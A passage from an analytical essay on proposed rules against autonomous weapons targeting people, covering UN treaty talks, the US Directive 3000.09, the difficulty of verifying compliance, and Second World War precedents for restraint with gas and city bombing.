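No treaty bars Russia or Ukraine from sending a machine to kill a drone operator, because the law of war treats an enemy soldier as a lawful target whether a person or software selects him. The northern and southern states would have to agree on a stricter rule, and each would have to believe that the other was keeping it. No government is known to have proposed the no-harm rule or the protection rule. But the Red Cross and several campaign groups want something close to the target-only rule, and governments have been discussing limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade.

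### Proposals to stop machines from aiming at people

The International Committee of the Red Cross calls for a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrict the rest. It repeated this call in November 2026, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). One of its legal advisers, Georgia Haines, shares Sparrow's doubt that a machine could recognise a soldier who is wounded or wants to surrender, as WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports.

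The proposed ban on targeting people applies the target-only rule to autonomous weapons alone. As in Canning's plan, people could still shoot enemy soldiers by remote control.

The British organisation Article 36, which campaigns for public scrutiny of weapons, argued for the same ban in a 2019 policy note by Maya Brehm. She doubts that software can apply legal ideas such as "direct participation in hostilities", which require judgement about each situation.

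Brehm rejects two common arguments from supporters of autonomous weapons, that engineers will improve the machines and that armies will use them only where there are no civilians. She calls Arkin's "ethical governor" a prime example of an imaginary technical fix. She also argues that emptying an area of civilians can gradually shift the burden of proof, so that anyone still there has to show he is not a target. If the southern army ordered everybody out of the town by Friday, it might treat a resident too ill to leave as a northern soldier on Saturday, even though the law presumes that people are civilians when there is doubt.

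Some of Brehm's objections would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. She argues that a person who decides on an attack must be able to give reasons for it and remain free to call it off, and that software which matches people to a profile treats them as objects. Like Sparrow's argument about respect, these objections don't apply to a gun vehicle with nobody inside, but Brehm still thinks a ban on targeting people would be too narrow. Many of her concerns extend to machines that attack things, although she accepts that such attacks may be justifiable in limited circumstances. Article 36 therefore wants more than the target-only rule but less than the no-harm rule.

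Like the landmine rules that Canning cited, the law of war's ban on lasers designed to blind people is a precedent for treating people and objects differently.

### Two more years of talks at the United Nations

The main negotiations take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. A group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible text before the treaty's review conference in November 2026. UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, citing the Washington Post, reports that the American and Russian delegations first had several safeguards removed. One would have required a person to verify any target that AI had identified. Others would have required weapons to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

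Even the deleted safeguards would not have imposed the target-only rule, because a person who verifies a target can approve an attack on a soldier as easily as one on a truck.

Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, came to the conference with a plan to negotiate a binding treaty within a year, but the talks ended on 21 November without agreement on it. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting, attributes this to Russian objections. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate", so the members agreed to "develop" an instrument over the next two years. They left open whether it will be binding. The conference's Swiss president said the work would clarify which weapons can be prohibited and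 which can only be regulated. A ban on machines that target people is therefore still possible, but nobody has agreed to one.

The convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision, and it has produced no new weapons law for 30 years. States that want a treaty could leave the process and write their own, as they did with the Ottawa Convention on landmines. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states supported negotiations.

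The Ottawa Convention, which bans antipersonnel landmines, suggests that such a treaty might influence countries that never join, but might also lose members that start to expect a war. The United States never ratified the convention, but WGCU notes that over time the country stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpile. More recently, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the convention because they feared Russia.

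### The American directive on autonomous weapons

U.S. policy is already more lenient towards some weapons that attack only equipment. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before full development and again before troops receive them. It exempts some weapons that select only equipment ("materiel") as targets. Most of these must be defensive and have an operator who can stop them. They can protect bases and crewed vessels from sudden or massed attacks, and they can protect uncrewed vehicles. The directive also exempts non-lethal, non-kinetic weapons used against equipment, which could include jammers.

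Under this policy, a supervised southern gun that shot down drones attacking a driverless truck would not need the senior review. A southern vehicle that hunted infantry or northern gun vehicles would need it. The directive therefore partly resembles the target-only rule, but it lets officials approve weapons that aim at people. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review when the military need is urgent.

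The directive is much further from the no-harm rule. It requires designers to minimise failures, but defines this as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level, not as "never engaging targets". An army under the no-harm rule would often have to refrain from engaging targets.

President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* explains. A week later, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risks a rapid rewrite would pose to American troops and allies, particularly if it cut back testing or human judgement. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline. By early December, the 2023 text was still the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have issued a new one without announcing it.

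An adversary could not rely on the directive, because it is an instruction from the Pentagon to its own staff and the Pentagon can change it without consulting anybody. A rule that constrained both sides would require each to make a promise to the other.

### Where governments stand, and the case against a ban

The United States opposes binding rules and proposed spending five years on voluntary guidelines instead. Just before the conference, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned in a speech against "quoting laws to men with swords". In September, the Pentagon had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

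Russia was the main obstacle at the talks in Geneva. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026) quotes campaigners who said that Russia, the United States and other leading makers of autonomous weapons wanted more freedom to develop them. Ukraine, which is fighting Russia in the war where machines already fight each other most often, was more open to rules. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua lists it among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one.

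China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the UN talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them. The ban would have covered few real weapons, because China's definition included only machines that nobody could switch off once they had started. WGCU listed the United States, Russia and Israel, but not China, as the likely opponents of binding rules in 2026.

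Some of the arguments against a ban are serious. The law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, so a government can oppose a new treaty without claiming that its machines are exempt from legal limits. Anderson and Waxman argued that weapons become autonomous gradually, which makes it hard to say where a ban should begin, and that a ban might rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians. Robots also keep soldiers out of danger. CSIS gives the example of an American fighter shot down over Iran in April 2026, after which it took 155 aircraft and hundreds of personnel to rescue the two crew members.

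These arguments support using robots in war more strongly than they support letting robots choose to attack people. An army could follow the target-only rule and still use machines to carry supplies, shoot down drones and destroy empty vehicles. The rule would hurt it most when it needed to attack infantry while the enemy was jamming its radio links, because its operators could not reach the machines to select the soldiers as targets and the machines would not be allowed to select them on their own. A ban that applied only to autonomous weapons would therefore be a greater disadvantage to the side with weaker communications.

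Opponents also worry that rivals would build the weapons regardless, a concern the American official Robert Work raised in 2016. CSIS argues that Russia is already learning from the use of autonomous drones in Ukraine, and that the United States can't catch up by deliberating. A rule that bound both sides would answer this objection only if each side could find out whether the other was cheating.

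### Why cheating would be hard to see

A satellite can photograph a missile silo, but a gun vehicle that follows the no-harm rule looks the same as one that doesn't. The two have the same gun, sensors and engine, and differ only in the software that decides whether to block a shot. A southern engineer could replace that software across the whole army overnight and restore the old version before an inspector arrived.

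Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that engineers can reprogram a weapon quickly to correct dangerous behaviour. This safety feature would also make it easier for a government to remove the rule protecting humans.

The decision to attack may be made outside the vehicle. CSIS describes command software that combines reports from many sensors, chooses targets and assigns weapons to them, and argues that the Pentagon should regulate this software as a weapon in its own right. Suppose a southern rocket launcher is 30 kilometres from its target. It can't detect whether a mechanic is there, so it relies on the command software's reports. An inspector could find nothing wrong with the launcher while a server in the southern capital was marking occupied buildings as empty.

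The no-harm rule binds machines but not people, so the southern government could also explain many deaths by claiming that a human operator had fired the fatal shot. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) notes that public information does not always show how far a person was involved in a particular attack.

A government may not know how well its own machines behave, so a southern minister could sincerely promise that hers never fire near people and be wrong. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon projects that use AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. The Pentagon's guidelines encourage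 such monitoring but don't require it.

### What inspectors could try

Inspectors from a neutral state could record a digital fingerprint of the approved software, a short code calculated from the whole program that changes if even one character does. A matching fingerprint at a surprise inspection would show that a vehicle had the approved version, but only if the inspectors could be sure that the fingerprint came from the program the vehicle really ran. A vehicle could be rigged to store the approved fingerprint and repeat it. Each legitimate update would also need a new inspection, and armies at war update their software constantly.

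A matching fingerprint also proves only that the program is unchanged, not that it follows the rule. To test that, inspectors could choose vehicles at random and place heated dummies beside their targets. But software can learn to recognise a test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them, and regulators missed this for years. Inspectors would have to make their tests look like real fighting, preferably near the front, though neither army would want them there.

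Both sides could also record each attack. The physicists Jürgen Altmann and Mark Gubrud suggested such a system in 2013 for a treaty that would require human control. Each state would keep its own recordings but give a digital fingerprint of each one to an international body at the time. If a death later led to a complaint, the state would hand over the recording, and the body could check that nobody had altered it. This would protect most military secrets until somebody complained. But a drone that explodes on its target destroys any recording it has not already sent, and jamming can stop it from sending one. A southern government could therefore hide an incriminating recording and claim that jamming had stopped the drone from sending it.

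The northern army could also examine captured southern machines, but it would have to get past the protection against tampering that armies have good reason to build into weapons. The American directive requires this protection, along with records that "relevant personnel" can audit, which doesn't include the enemy's personnel. What northern engineers learned would also help them fool the southern machines.

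### Fifteen attacks on people

If inspection fails, the northern government can still count the casualties. But some people would be hurt even if both armies were honest. Suppose, with invented figures, that southern machines make 10,000 attacks in a month. People are near the target in 5% of them, or 500, and the machines fail to detect those people 2% of the time. An honest southern army would attack people by mistake about 10 times a month. If the southern government secretly added five deliberate attacks, northern investigators would find about 15 attacks on people.

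Fifteen attacks in a month is weak evidence of cheating, because an honest army will make 15 or more by mistake in about 8% of months if the mistakes are independent of each other. The northern government has to decide how many attacks to tolerate before it accuses the southern government of cheating and retaliates.

| Northern government retaliates at | Chance per month of punishing an honest army | Chance per month of catching the cheat |
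|---|---|---|
| 12 attacks | 30% | 87% |
| 15 attacks | 8% | 54% |
| 20 attacks | 0.3% | 8% |

With a limit of 12, a government would catch most cheating but would also punish an honest army in nearly one month out of three. Raising the limit to 20 would almost eliminate wrongful punishment, but the government would miss a cheating army in 92% of months. Even a limit of 15 would be dangerous over a long war, because if both armies were honest and both governments used it, there would be an 87% chance that at least one government wrongly accused the other within a year.

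A single wrong accusation could end the rule. Suppose the southern army makes 15 honest mistakes in March, and the northern government responds in April with five deliberate attacks on southern soldiers. Southern officials, who know their side kept the rule, count about 15 attacks by northern machines and conclude that the northern government has been cheating. Each government has good evidence that the other broke the rule first. The threat of permanent retaliation could keep two states from mixing people with their machines, but it works badly when honest mistakes can look like cheating.

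Counting for longer would help if both sides agreed on how often the machines make mistakes. Over a year, the honest army would make about 120 and the cheat's total would be about 180, a gap far too large to be luck. But the southern government could claim that smoke and winter clothing made its machines fail to detect people 3% of the time instead of 2%, which would also produce 15 attacks on people a month. Counting alone cannot distinguish a cheat from an honest army with slightly worse sensors. It also cannot rule out that the northern army has moved more people in among its vehicles, because the honest total also rises to 15 a month when 7.5% of attacks, instead of 5%, happen near people.

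The victims' identities may be better evidence of intent than their number. Accidental attacks would mostly hit whoever happened to be near a vehicle. If five of the fifteen attacks hit senior drone engineers, the northern government would have reason to suspect a plan. The southern government could avoid this suspicion by targeting ordinary soldiers, but it would gain less from killing them.

The two states could also agree to pay for every person their machines hurt, whatever the reason, using money each had deposited with a neutral country before the war. Nobody would have to prove intent, and each army would have a reason to improve its sensors. This seems the best available remedy for small violations. It would not deter a government that thought killing an engineer was worth the fine, or one that was about to lose the province.

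### When one side is losing

Britain and Germany never used poison gas against each other on the battlefield during the Second World War, although both had large stocks of it. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of gas in war but not its possession. In July 1944, with German flying bombs falling on London, Churchill asked his military chiefs to study using gas against Germany, and they advised against it. Germany had nerve agents far deadlier than any Allied gas and did not use them even while its armies were collapsing.

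Britain and Germany held back from using gas against each other because each expected the other to retaliate, and neither had much reason to think that gas would win the war. Compassion does not explain the restraint, since the Nazi government was murdering Jews and other prisoners in gas chambers at the same time, and Japan used gas in China, which could not reply in kind. Cheating would also have been obvious, because soldiers know when they have been gassed. In December 1943, a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari hit an American ship with a secret cargo of mustard gas, and hundreds of people were poisoned. An investigation traced the gas to the ship, and the accident did not start a gas war.

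The restraint on bombing cities collapsed much sooner. On 1 September 1939, President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians in undefended cities, and Britain, France and Germany agreed on condition that their enemies did the same. Germany bombed Warsaw that month, but at first Britain and Germany mostly spared each other's cities. On 10 May 1940, German aircraft bombed Freiburg, in Germany, by mistake, killing 57 people, and German propagandists blamed the enemy. A few days later, after Germany had bombed Rotterdam and while the Allies were losing in France, British bombers began attacking industry in the Ruhr. In late August, German crews bombed central London, apparently against orders. Churchill sent bombers to Berlin the next night, and in September the German air force began months of raids on London.

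Historians disagree about how much the stray bombs mattered. The German air force was failing to defeat the British one and might have changed targets anyway, much as Gartzke expects a side to do when its first plan fails. Britain had its own reason to bomb Germany in May, because its army was in retreat and bombers were one of the few ways it could still hurt Germany. But in both months, neither government could be sure whether the other had deliberately broken the limits on bombing.

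The no-harm rule resembles the restraint on bombing in the ways that matter most. Machines would hit people by mistake, so a deliberate violation would be hard to recognise. A losing side would also gain a lot by breaking the rule, because a gun vehicle that can shoot infantry is far more useful than one that can't. Gas offered neither Britain nor Germany a comparable advantage.

Fear of retaliation could still keep both sides to the rule for some time. Suppose the northern army has 200 machines left and the southern army has 800. If the northern government lets its machines fire on people, the southern government can do the same with four times as many, and the northern infantry at the rail junction will face all of them. As long as those soldiers are within reach, the north, which is losing, has more to fear from the end of the rule than the south. That changes if the northern government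 gives up the junction and withdraws its infantry, because the southern machines would then have fewer soldiers to threaten.

This deterrent works only if the southern state can remove the rule from its machines. If it built the rule permanently into the hardware, inspectors could check the rule more easily and the northern government could trust it more. But the southern machines could then never retaliate, and the southern state would have to rely on its infantry and bombers to punish a violation.
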